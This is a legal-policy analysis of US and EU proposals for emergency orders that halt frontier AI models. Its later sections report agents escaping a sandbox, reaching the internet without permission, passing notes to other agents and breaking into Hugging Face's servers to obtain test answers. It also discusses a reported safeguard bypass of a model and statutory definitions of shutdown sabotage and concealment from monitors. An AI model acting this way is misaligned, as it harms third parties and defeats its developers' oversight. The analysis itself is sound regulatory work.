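The earlier hospital example shows how an order would work. A researcher has published a trick that gets past the hospital model's filters, and the company needs six weeks to repair them. If the company is large enough to have an IVO, and the IVO decides the flaw poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

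Under the U.S. House bill, an IVO would have a good reason to make that referral. It could lose its licence if a model it approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct, so failing to make the referral would rarely lead to a lawsuit.

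The Secretary can act without a referral, which matters because smaller developers have no IVO. If there is a referral, the Secretary has no deadline for acting on it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but can issue an order even if the Under Secretary objects.

The Secretary then makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent, and normally warns the company and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum time for this. A Secretary might allow two days, which is too short for a six-week repair, although the company could use the time to withdraw the model voluntarily. If the risk is too imminent for a warning, the Secretary can skip it but must explain why in writing.

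The table counts the days from the moment the company receives the provisional order.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Company's deadline for requesting an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Secretary's deadline for deciding, if the company made its request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, unless a final order has already replaced it |
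| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends, unless the Secretary renews it |

If the company requests a hearing earlier, the provisional order can end before day 45. If it does not request one, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten days end.

The Secretary can limit the order to particular users, purposes or means of access, so hospital security staff could keep using the model to find flaws while the general public lost access. The Secretary could also allow sales to resume whenever certain safeguards are in place.

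Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers modified versions of the halted model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. The order also binds anyone who knows about it and helps the company break it, such as a cloud provider that keeps the model running.

Each violation can cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaching the bill's standing duties. That alone may not deter a company. In the earlier example, halting the model cost the company and its customers $1 billion a month, while a single continuing violation would cost at most about $300 million a month. But anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, also faces up to ten years in prison, and few executives would risk that to keep a product on sale.

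### What the Secretary must prove

At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of proving that "adequate evidence supports the order", but the bill does not define "adequate evidence". The summary from Lori Trahan's office describes the burden as "justifying the order", which sounds more demanding than the bill's wording.

"Adequate evidence" already has a meaning in federal contracting. The rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened, and an agency can suspend a contractor it suspects of fraud on that basis. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared this standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. If a hearing officer applied this standard, a credible tip with a 40% chance of being true might well be enough.

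The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, and makes the final decision on the company's request. The Supreme Court has long allowed agencies to combine such roles. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), it let a medical board investigate a doctor and then judge the case. A hearing can still expose simple mistakes. If officials tested a version of the model that the company had already replaced, the company could quickly show this, and a Secretary who ignored it would struggle to defend the decision in court.

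### When a court can intervene

No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary never issues a final order, the bar on review remains. For example, the hospital model's developer could finish its repairs on day 42 and the order could lapse on day 45 without a judge deciding whether the risk had been imminent.

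A Secretary who doubted that an order would survive in court could therefore keep a model off the market for about six weeks. A second provisional order against the same activity needs materially different facts, but even six weeks is a long time for a company whose competitors release a new model every few months.

Drug businesses have had much better access to the courts than the FRONTIER Act's rules allow. In 2012, Cardinal Health persuaded a judge to temporarily block its suspension, and the pharmacy in Oak Hill got its suspension cancelled after 85 days. Under the Act's rules, neither could have asked a judge to review the government's evidence during the first weeks of its suspension.

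The bar on judicial review would be hardest to defend in a criminal case. Suppose an executive defies a provisional order, and prosecutors bring charges after the order has lapsed. The executive would want to argue that the order was unlawful, but under the bill no court could consider that argument. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors use earlier deportation orders to convict two men of illegal re-entry, because flawed hearings had denied the men any chance of judicial review of those orders. A judge might apply the same principle to an unreviewable emergency order.

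After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for its decision, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Each renewal counts as a new final order, so the company can challenge it too.

The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In the case of the tip, the judge would mainly ask whether the Secretary had considered the important evidence and explained the decision sensibly. The judge might have to uphold the order even if they would have left the model running themselves.

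The same test applies even to temporarily pausing the order. Judges can usually suspend a government decision if the challenger is likely to win and would suffer serious harm while waiting. The FRONTIER Act allows judges to suspend a final order "only if" they determine it is arbitrary or unlawful. Read strictly, that would require something close to a final ruling before the company could get any relief.

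### Anthropic's draft bill

Under Anthropic's draft, the process would also begin with an outside evaluator's report, but the Commerce Department itself could not then halt the model. According to Hashim, the department would have to make its own case to a federal judge, who would decide every question "without deference" and consider the harm that blocking the model would cause.

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a single court in Washington would hear these petitions and could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The 37-page draft was unfinished, with several time limits and penalty amounts still in brackets or blank. It would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act because its compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶.

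| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who first decides that a risk is imminent? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge |
| Can people use the model while the two sides argue? | Not if a provisional order halts it | Probably, unless the judge quickly grants a temporary restraining order |
| What must the government show? | Adequate evidence, at a hearing after the order | A detailed case, before the order |
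| Must anyone consider the cost of halting the model? | No | Yes, the judge |
| How long does the first order last? | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| Does the judge defer to the department? | Largely, on the facts | No |

If the law allows it, a judge who sees convincing evidence can grant a temporary restraining order within hours. But when the evidence is technical and incomplete, the department might need a week to turn a test result into a case that a judge with no background in machine learning could follow. The hospital model would remain on sale during that week.

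While the government is still uncertain, the FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the company and its customers, whereas Anthropic's draft leaves the public to bear the risk. For a danger that could kill hundreds of people, the FRONTIER Act's choice seems better for the first few days. It is harder to justify for 45 days, because a judge could review the evidence in the first week while the model stays off sale.

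### Calvin's and Bullock's objections

Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft tells the judge to weigh only the harm of blocking a model, and said it made him "viscerally angry". When deciding whether to grant an ordinary preliminary injunction, a judge compares what each side stands to lose. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court weighed harm to whales from naval sonar against the Navy's need to train its sailors. An instruction to consider only one side would be unusual, although nothing reported about the draft would forbid a judge from considering the other.

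Calvin also thinks the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting a frontier model. According to Hashim, the draft would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Today, a state attorney general could try to persuade a state judge that a dangerous model is a public nuisance. The FRONTIER Act would still allow this, because it preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers.

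Charlie Bullock objects that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits", which is a problem for the first step of the procedure. If an evaluator finds nothing, the department would have little evidence to show a judge.

In the reply Mowshowitz quotes, Anthony Cimino did not answer Calvin's point about one-sided weighing, but said Anthropic would continue discussing the standard of proof. He conceded more on state powers, saying states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and also in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". The latter might allow a state to require an off switch, but would not necessarily allow a state judge to order anyone to use it.

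### The dispute in the Senate

The same disagreement reached the Senate negotiations. In September, Reuters reported that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, give the government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that month that the negotiators were already divided over how far to go.

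By late October, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold. Newsquawk, citing the congressional news outlet Punchbowl, reports that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power" (*US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*). The company was also pushing for mandatory public disclosure of risks from AI systems.

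Injunctions normally come from courts, so an ongoing injunction power might let the department seek a court order whenever it found a dangerous model, even without an emergency. It might instead let the department issue such orders itself. Either would go well beyond Anthropic's leaked draft, which lets the department act only on imminent risks and limits the first order to 45 days.

The objection may be consistent with what Anthropic has publicly supported. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, quotes Dario Amodei's June essay as calling for a power to block models that pose "unacceptable risks" and for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A company can support giving the government a power and still think a particular version has too few safeguards. But Anthropic would be subject to the power, so legislators have good reason to discount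 its view of where the limits should be.

Another bipartisan bill, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The test, as described, considers what a system can do but not how soon it might do it. With a test that broad, almost all the protection against misuse of this power would have to come from procedure.

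### What other officials could still do

The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause prevents the rest of the federal government from avoiding these procedures. If imminent catastrophic risk is the reason for a restriction "in whole or in substantial part", officials cannot rely on any other law to impose it unless that law expressly refers to the Act's emergency section. An order that breaks this rule is unenforceable, and the developer can sue immediately, without the wait that applies to a provisional order.

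Because the clause depends on the reason for an action, officials can still restrict a model on other grounds, such as possible use by a foreign army, a breach of contract by its developer, or a danger that is not imminent. An official who wants to avoid a hearing therefore has a reason to describe the danger in other terms or not mention it.

The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how hard it can be to tell why a government has restricted a model. The government cited national security when it imposed them on 12 June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Six days later, Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that House members from both parties had demanded the government's reasons.

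The government acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to S&P Global, Commerce Department official Kessler told legislators that such letters do not necessarily go through the same consultation between agencies as licences do. Rozenshtein called the government's letter "standardless".

HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Anthropic cooperated instead of suing. The Commerce Department let some vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The episode lasted about 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, a company that had requested a hearing on the first day might still have been waiting for the decision when the controls were lifted.

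If the Act had applied, Anthropic would have had to show that the government's real reason was an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts sometimes examine whether an official explanation is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. But the Court in that case had an unusually large file of internal emails and testimony. A company that received only a short letter would have much less evidence.

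Stanciuc describes a broader ban in Anthropic's draft, under which no other agency or official could suspend a model for any reason. Yet Cimino wrote that the court procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". The two descriptions are compatible only if an export restriction does not count as suspending a model. In June, though, an export restriction took two models offline for everyone because Anthropic could not exclude only foreign nationals. The revised draft will need to settle whether the ban covers an export restriction with that effect.

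### Who interprets "imminent"

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still find an agency's view persuasive. They must also respect choices that Congress has left to the agency.

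A judge reviewing a final order would decide afresh whether "a present or impending catastrophic risk" requires harm to be near, because that is a question about the meaning of a statute. This holds even though the FRONTIER Act does not use the words "without deference". The clause giving the Secretary "final authority" to make the finding, which the Secretary might cite in response, mainly settles that the Under Secretary has no veto and does not mention the power to define terms.

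Judges would defer much more to the Secretary on the facts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), nuclear regulators had assumed that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The Supreme Court upheld their decision and held that judges must generally defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions in its own field. A forecast of what an escaped model would do is such a prediction, though judges might defer less to a new office with little experience of AI than they did to the nuclear regulators.

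After *Loper Bright*, the two bills differ more over who judges the evidence than over who interprets "imminent." In the case of the tip, a judge would decide under either bill whether the law requires an attack to be close. Under Anthropic's draft only, the judge would also decide afresh whether the gang was likely to attack.

*Loper Bright* helps a developer only if a case reaches a judge. If every order lapsed or ended in a settlement before becoming final, years might pass before a court interpreted the definition.

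### Halting a model before a hearing

The Constitution's guarantee of due process usually requires the federal government to hold a hearing before it takes property, except in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), coal companies challenged a law under which officials could order a surface mine to stop work immediately if it endangered the public. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that protecting health and safety can justify acting first and holding the hearing afterwards. It accepted that officials would sometimes make mistakes, as they do under any regulatory programme.

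The ruling supports provisional orders, but the mining companies had protections that the FRONTIER Act lacks. The government had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the companies could seek review in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may wait 30 days for a decision and cannot ask a court to review the order itself until it becomes final. But the Act normally requires a warning before the order, which the mining law did not.

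Other cases suggest that 30 days is acceptable. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed regulators to suspend a bank president whom a grand jury had indicted, although he might have had to wait 90 days for a decision. The indictment mattered because it gave some independent assurance that the suspension was justified. An IVO's referral could serve the same purpose for an AI model, and a cautious Secretary would want one even though the bill does not require it.

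However, a decision that comes after the penalty is over may be too late. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a horse trainer who received a 15-day suspension after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. New York's law set no deadline for a hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide. The Supreme Court held that the trainer was entitled to a prompt hearing, since he could have served the whole suspension before learning whether he deserved it. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines fall only slightly inside the 45 days, so a company could win on day 40, after most of that period has passed.

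### Is the definition too vague?

A law can be unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. The FRONTIER Act punishes a company for disobeying an order, not for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. The order must identify the model, describe the restrictions and set a timetable, so a developer knows what the law requires before it can break it, even if "present or impending" is unclear, as developers could complain.

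The complaint about arbitrary enforcement is more serious, because a loose definition lets the Secretary choose among many models with similar flaws. But a vagueness challenge would probably fail, because an emergency order concerns a real model. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing law that required judges to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate its "serious potential risk" of injury, but said it did not doubt laws that apply words such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

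*Hodel* supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. The coal companies had persuaded a lower court that the mining law's standards were too loose, and the Supreme Court disagreed. But the mining law defined imminent danger as harm that one could reasonably expect before anyone had time to fix the problem, while the FRONTIER Act gives judges much less guidance.

### Free speech and retaliation

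A developer might also argue that an emergency order restricts speech, because a model produces text and people use it to write. Courts have not settled the matter. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

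That distinction would help the Secretary more with an order against an agent that breaks into hospital networks than with one against a model that explains how to make a virus. The first order is aimed at what the agent does, while the second is aimed partly at information and looks more like censorship.

If judges did treat an order as censorship, the procedure would matter even more. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner challenged a law requiring him to submit films to a state board before showing them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and go to court promptly, and may hold up a film only briefly before a judge decides. A provisional order that no judge can review for 45 days would have trouble meeting those requirements. Anthropic's draft, which requires the government to go to court first, would meet them much more easily.

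A developer could also claim that the Secretary had halted its model to punish it for criticizing the government. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on a similar claim. The company had criticized the Pentagon's views on how the military should use AI. The judge found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its own model. But the next month, a divided appeals court upheld a parallel measure against the company under a different law.

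The FRONTIER Act leaves unclear whether a developer could bring a retaliation claim while an order is provisional. One sentence in the bill preserves claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A retaliation claim would instead challenge the Secretary's motive for a particular order, and the government could argue that it has to wait until the order becomes final.

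A judge might well refuse to read the sentence so narrowly. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after learning that he was gay, and argued that no court could review the decision. The Supreme Court let his constitutional claims go ahead because Congress had not clearly ruled them out, and ruling them out would have raised a serious constitutional question. The FRONTIER Act's bar on reviewing provisional orders is more explicit than the CIA's statute, so the government would have a better argument than it had in *Webster*.

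## How could the definition be made more precise, and how would it apply to the events of 2026?

Congress could settle some of these disputes before they reach a court by replacing "present or impending" with more exact words. Lawyers usually call this a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because a police officer needs only a radar gun to apply it. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because someone has to judge afterwards what was reasonable on that road in that weather.

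Two Supreme Court cases about railway crossings show how a rule can fail. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot tell whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that a train may arrive while the driver is walking back to the car. The Court abandoned Holmes's rule and let a jury decide whether the driver had been careful enough.

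In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is set. Legislators set a rule's content before people act, while judges and officials set much of a standard's content afterwards. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it is worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

A standard suits emergency orders, which would probably be rare and unlike one another. But a rule would better suit developers, who decide much more often whether to release a model or restart a training run and would like to know beforehand what could get the model halted. "Present or impending" is a standard, and the FRONTIER Act gives officials no list of factors to consider when they apply it.

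### Comparing the danger with the time a repair takes

Several older safety laws measure a danger against the ordinary procedure. The FRONTIER Act has no such procedure for taking a model off the market, but a definition could use the time a repair takes:

> A catastrophic risk is imminent if the harm could reasonably be expected to occur before the developer corrects the condition that creates the risk, or if the developer is about to take a step that would make correction impossible.

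The last part covers the publication of a model's weights. The rest gives both sides something to measure, such as how long a company needs to repair its filters. If the repair takes six weeks, they can argue about what could happen in that time.

The developer usually knows best how long a repair will take, but it has a reason to promise a quick one, since fewer harms can occur in a shorter time. Congress could discourage unrealistic promises by letting the Secretary of Commerce act at once if the developer misses its own deadline. The clause also needs to require an IVO or an official to confirm that the repair worked, because the developer may wrongly believe that it did.

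Like most of the older definitions, the clause excludes unlikely disasters. Changing the words to "could occur" would include them, along with almost every other imaginable danger.

### Listing factors to weigh

A definition could instead direct the Secretary to consider several things together:

> In deciding whether a catastrophic risk is imminent, the Secretary shall consider how soon the harm could occur, how likely and how large it is, whether anyone could reverse it, how well the developer's safeguards work, and what harm the order itself would cause.

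This clause has the widest reach. It would let a Secretary halt a model over a small chance of a pandemic, or leave one running because hospitals depend on it. It would also require officials to weigh the harm from halting a model against the harm from leaving it running, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft bill requires for an emergency order.

A statutory list of factors offers developers little certainty, because two Secretaries could consider the same factors and reach opposite conclusions. It would still help a judge review the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem. With a list in the statute, the parties would not have to argue about which aspects are important. A Secretary who ignored how well the safeguards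 worked would probably lose in court, but one who discussed every factor in a page or two would probably win, even with a weak case.

### Listing events

The clause that is easiest to apply would name events that officials can confirm:

> A model poses an imminent catastrophic risk if, in the previous 30 days,
>
> (a) someone has obtained its weights without permission;
>
> (b) it has gained access to a computer system or network that its developer had not authorized it to use; or
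>
> (c) it has crossed a capability threshold in its developer's safety framework, and the safeguards required at that threshold are missing or have failed.

The Secretary would not have to forecast deaths or damage. The definition of a critical safety incident in the U.S. House of Representatives bill already contains much of such a list. At present, developers only have to report those incidents. Congress could add a cross-reference so that the same incidents could also justify a provisional order.

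An order issued after a model is stolen binds the developer and anyone who knowingly helps the developer, but not the thieves. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's storage of a model, while the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could therefore make better security a condition of using the model, but could not order a company to guard weights it only stores.

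Escapes are easy to prove but vary widely in seriousness. Item (b) covers both a model that reads one forbidden web page and one that breaks into a bank. Item (c) depends on thresholds that developers set themselves, so it would reward developers who set high ones.

A list may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If a model's escape lets the government halt a training run, a company has a reason not to investigate an odd entry in its logs. The reporting duty and its penalties counter that incentive, but only if someone recognizes the incident. Congress could weaken the incentive by giving a company that reports promptly more time to respond before the government issues an order.

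Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that the Hugging Face breach had led Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to seek new provisions on containing models. He was pushing for a committee session in September to amend the bill. Breaking a containment rule would lead to a fine if the rule were in the part of the bill on standing duties, but could lead to a halt if it were in the emergency section.

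### Setting a number

A clause could also state a probability and a period:

> A catastrophic risk is imminent if there is at least a one in 1,000 chance that the harm will occur within 180 days.

A numerical probability threshold looks like the most exact option. Such thresholds work in aviation, where Federal Aviation Administration guidance treats a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems as acceptable only if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or less. Engineers can estimate such small probabilities because they have failure records for the parts and can test them separately.

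Nobody has comparable records for frontier models. In the earlier example of a billion-dollar cyberattack, reasonable errors in three inputs changed the estimated chance over 45 days from 0.05% to 28%. A threshold of 0.1% falls inside that range, so the clause would have to specify whether officials should use their best estimate or a cautious one. The government would often be unable to act if it had to use its best estimate, but a cautious estimate could let it halt many models that people know little about.

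A developer's models can also each fall below the threshold while their combined risk exceeds it. Suppose a company runs ten models, each with an independent 0.09% chance of causing a catastrophe within 180 days. None reaches the 0.1% threshold, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰, or about 0.9%, nine times the threshold. Congress could apply the threshold to the combined risk from all of a developer's models, but then the Secretary would need a way to choose which one to halt.

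A number in the definition would still have the advantage of requiring officials to write down an estimate, so that a judge, a company or a later Secretary could see which assumption produced it.

### Leaving the definition to an agency

Congress could decide that it knows too little to write the test itself:

> Within 180 days, the Under Secretary shall issue a regulation that specifies when a catastrophic risk is imminent, and shall review it every year.

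The FRONTIER Act sets 180-day deadlines for three sets of regulations, none of which concerns imminence. The closest is the set on IVOs, because IVOs must decide whether a risk is imminent before they refer a model to the Secretary. The Under Secretary could use those regulations to explain when an IVO should make a referral. That would come close to defining imminence, although the Secretary could argue that the explanation binds only IVOs.

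If Congress expressly instructed Commerce to define the term, the definition would be much harder to challenge in court than Commerce's reading of "present or impending" would be today. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must respect a choice that Congress has left to an agency.

A regulation can be as exact as a rule and can change when models do. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) similarly suggests that officials could publish an export control based on a model's technical features once they know which features concern them, so that every developer would know whether the control covered its models.

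The drawback is that the officials who write the regulation work for the officials who want to use the power. A new administration could rewrite the regulation to cover almost any model, or almost none. The bill requires public notice and comment, so a rewrite would take months, and a Secretary could not easily change the definition the day before an order. Congress would also need to supply a definition for the period before the regulation took effect, so it would still have to make the original choice.

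### Two laws that avoid the word

Article 93 of the EU AI Act does not require a risk to be imminent. It lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

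The same article lets the Commission ask for safeguards after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but it does not expressly attach that condition to a recall. Neither power depends on how soon harm might occur. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding instead of recalling the model.

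This standard is very broad. European courts can narrow it through the principle of proportionality, under which a measure must not go further than its purpose requires. An American judge reviewing an emergency order could not rely on that general principle. Article 93 also concerns models on the EU market, so it would do little about a research model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

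The second law is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the bill never uses the phrase "catastrophic harm", and it allows the Secretary to issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred".

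A covered incident is one of four things:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

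None of these counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Because this definition is a list of events, the Secretary could act the morning after a model resisted a shutdown command, without forecasting anything. But if a model could teach a novice to make a virus, the Secretary probably could not act until ten people had died. Loss of control is broad enough that it might include a coding agent that cheats on a customer's task. The bill addresses this by requiring the response to be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy", so immediacy affects how strong an order can be, but not whether the Secretary can issue one.

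The company could reach a court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. If the Secretary did not answer the request within five days, it would fail.

The bill also has a gap that its sponsors probably did not intend. It covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, the bill would not cover any model in the year of its release, and would never cover a model that a company does not sell. The Department could change the definition by regulation.

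### Four events under three tests

The table applies the FRONTIER Act's wording and two of the sample clauses above to four events of 2026. "Harm before repair" is the clause that makes the comparison with repair time, and "listed event" is the clause with items (a) to (c). No official or judge has ruled on any of these questions, so the answers come from applying each text to the public facts.

| Event | FRONTIER Act | Harm before repair | Listed event |
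|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July | Arguably, while the intrusion lasted | Probably not | Yes, from 26 May |
| Government restricts Claude Fable 5, June | No on Anthropic's account; possibly on another | Probably not | No, unless a narrow bypass counts as failed safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Companies disclose cryptographic weaknesses, December | Unclear before release | No, if the test is the developer's own repair | No |

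### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face, and that an internal research model did most of this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal server |
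| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity knocks out the server |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the server, and agents regain internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed login credentials, break into Hugging Face and take control of several groups of its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
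| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The models' conduct fits the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk in two ways, because they carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But they obtained only limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system, and the harm OpenAI has reported is far below the definition's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

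The Secretary would have had to argue from what could have happened next. The agents were trying to get the answers to their test and showed no sign of trying to destroy anything. But at least one recognized that the attack was arguably unauthorized, and the group continued anyway. A Secretary could reasonably worry that agents with so much access and so little restraint might corrupt or delete data that many companies depend on. OpenAI could reply that a loss of more than $1 billion was speculative. The Secretary's argument seems plausible but not strong.

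By the time the government could have known which company to give an emergency order to, there was little left for the order to stop. OpenAI had begun stopping the tests on 19 July. OpenAI (2026) reported in updates to its first statement that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. Since an emergency order does not cover storage, the Secretary could at most have forbidden OpenAI to start using the model again.

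An order might have been more useful against GPT-5.6 Sol, another model that took part. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public collection. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test. The Secretary could have restricted only internal tests of that kind until OpenAI could isolate them properly. This would not have affected customers.

Any order would depend on whether the research model's training passed the Act's compute threshold, which OpenAI's account does not show. It describes the model's size only as comparable to that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

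Under the harm-before-repair clause, the relevant period has to include the time OpenAI took to notice the problem, since nobody can repair a fault they don't know about. OpenAI took 11 days, counting from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access. Even so, it would be hard to show that anyone should have expected a catastrophe in that time.

The listed-event clause would clearly have applied on 26 May, when an agent reached the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not understand how significant the agents' communication was. A legal trigger might have led the team to report what it saw to people who could stop the training, but it might equally have made the team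 more reluctant to write it down.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, OpenAI could have argued that everything happened during an evaluation, which the bill excludes. The Department could have answered that Hugging Face was never part of the evaluation. That answer seems better, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill might not have covered the research model anyway, because OpenAI never sold it.

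### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

The government's letter of 12 June gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company saw a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, gives a more serious account, in which a US company told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the model to find unknown flaws and write working attack code.

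People were already using the model, so any catastrophic risk it posed was "present" under the FRONTIER Act, and the case depends on whether there was such a risk. If Anthropic's account is right, there was none, partly because the bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is not publicly available. If the other account is right, there might have been a catastrophic risk, provided the attack code could have caused more than $1 billion in damage. Deciding which account is right would require the researchers' report and the government's own tests. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted in June that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

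The formal grounds for the letter also differed from anything in the FRONTIER Act. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department relied on powers over emerging technologies and over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he lifted the controls. If those were the real reasons, the Act's exclusivity clause would not have stopped the letter.

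A customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the Department's authority. The FRONTIER Act gives only the developer the right to challenge an unauthorized restriction, so such a customer would need some other legal ground.

The harm-before-repair clause would probably not have allowed an order, because no public evidence suggests that anyone was about to use the trick for a large attack. It is also unclear which safeguards Anthropic changed and whether they had been inadequate. In a letter on 26 June that let some organizations use Mythos 5 again, Lutnick wrote that the company had worked with the government to address the risks and had made "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026).

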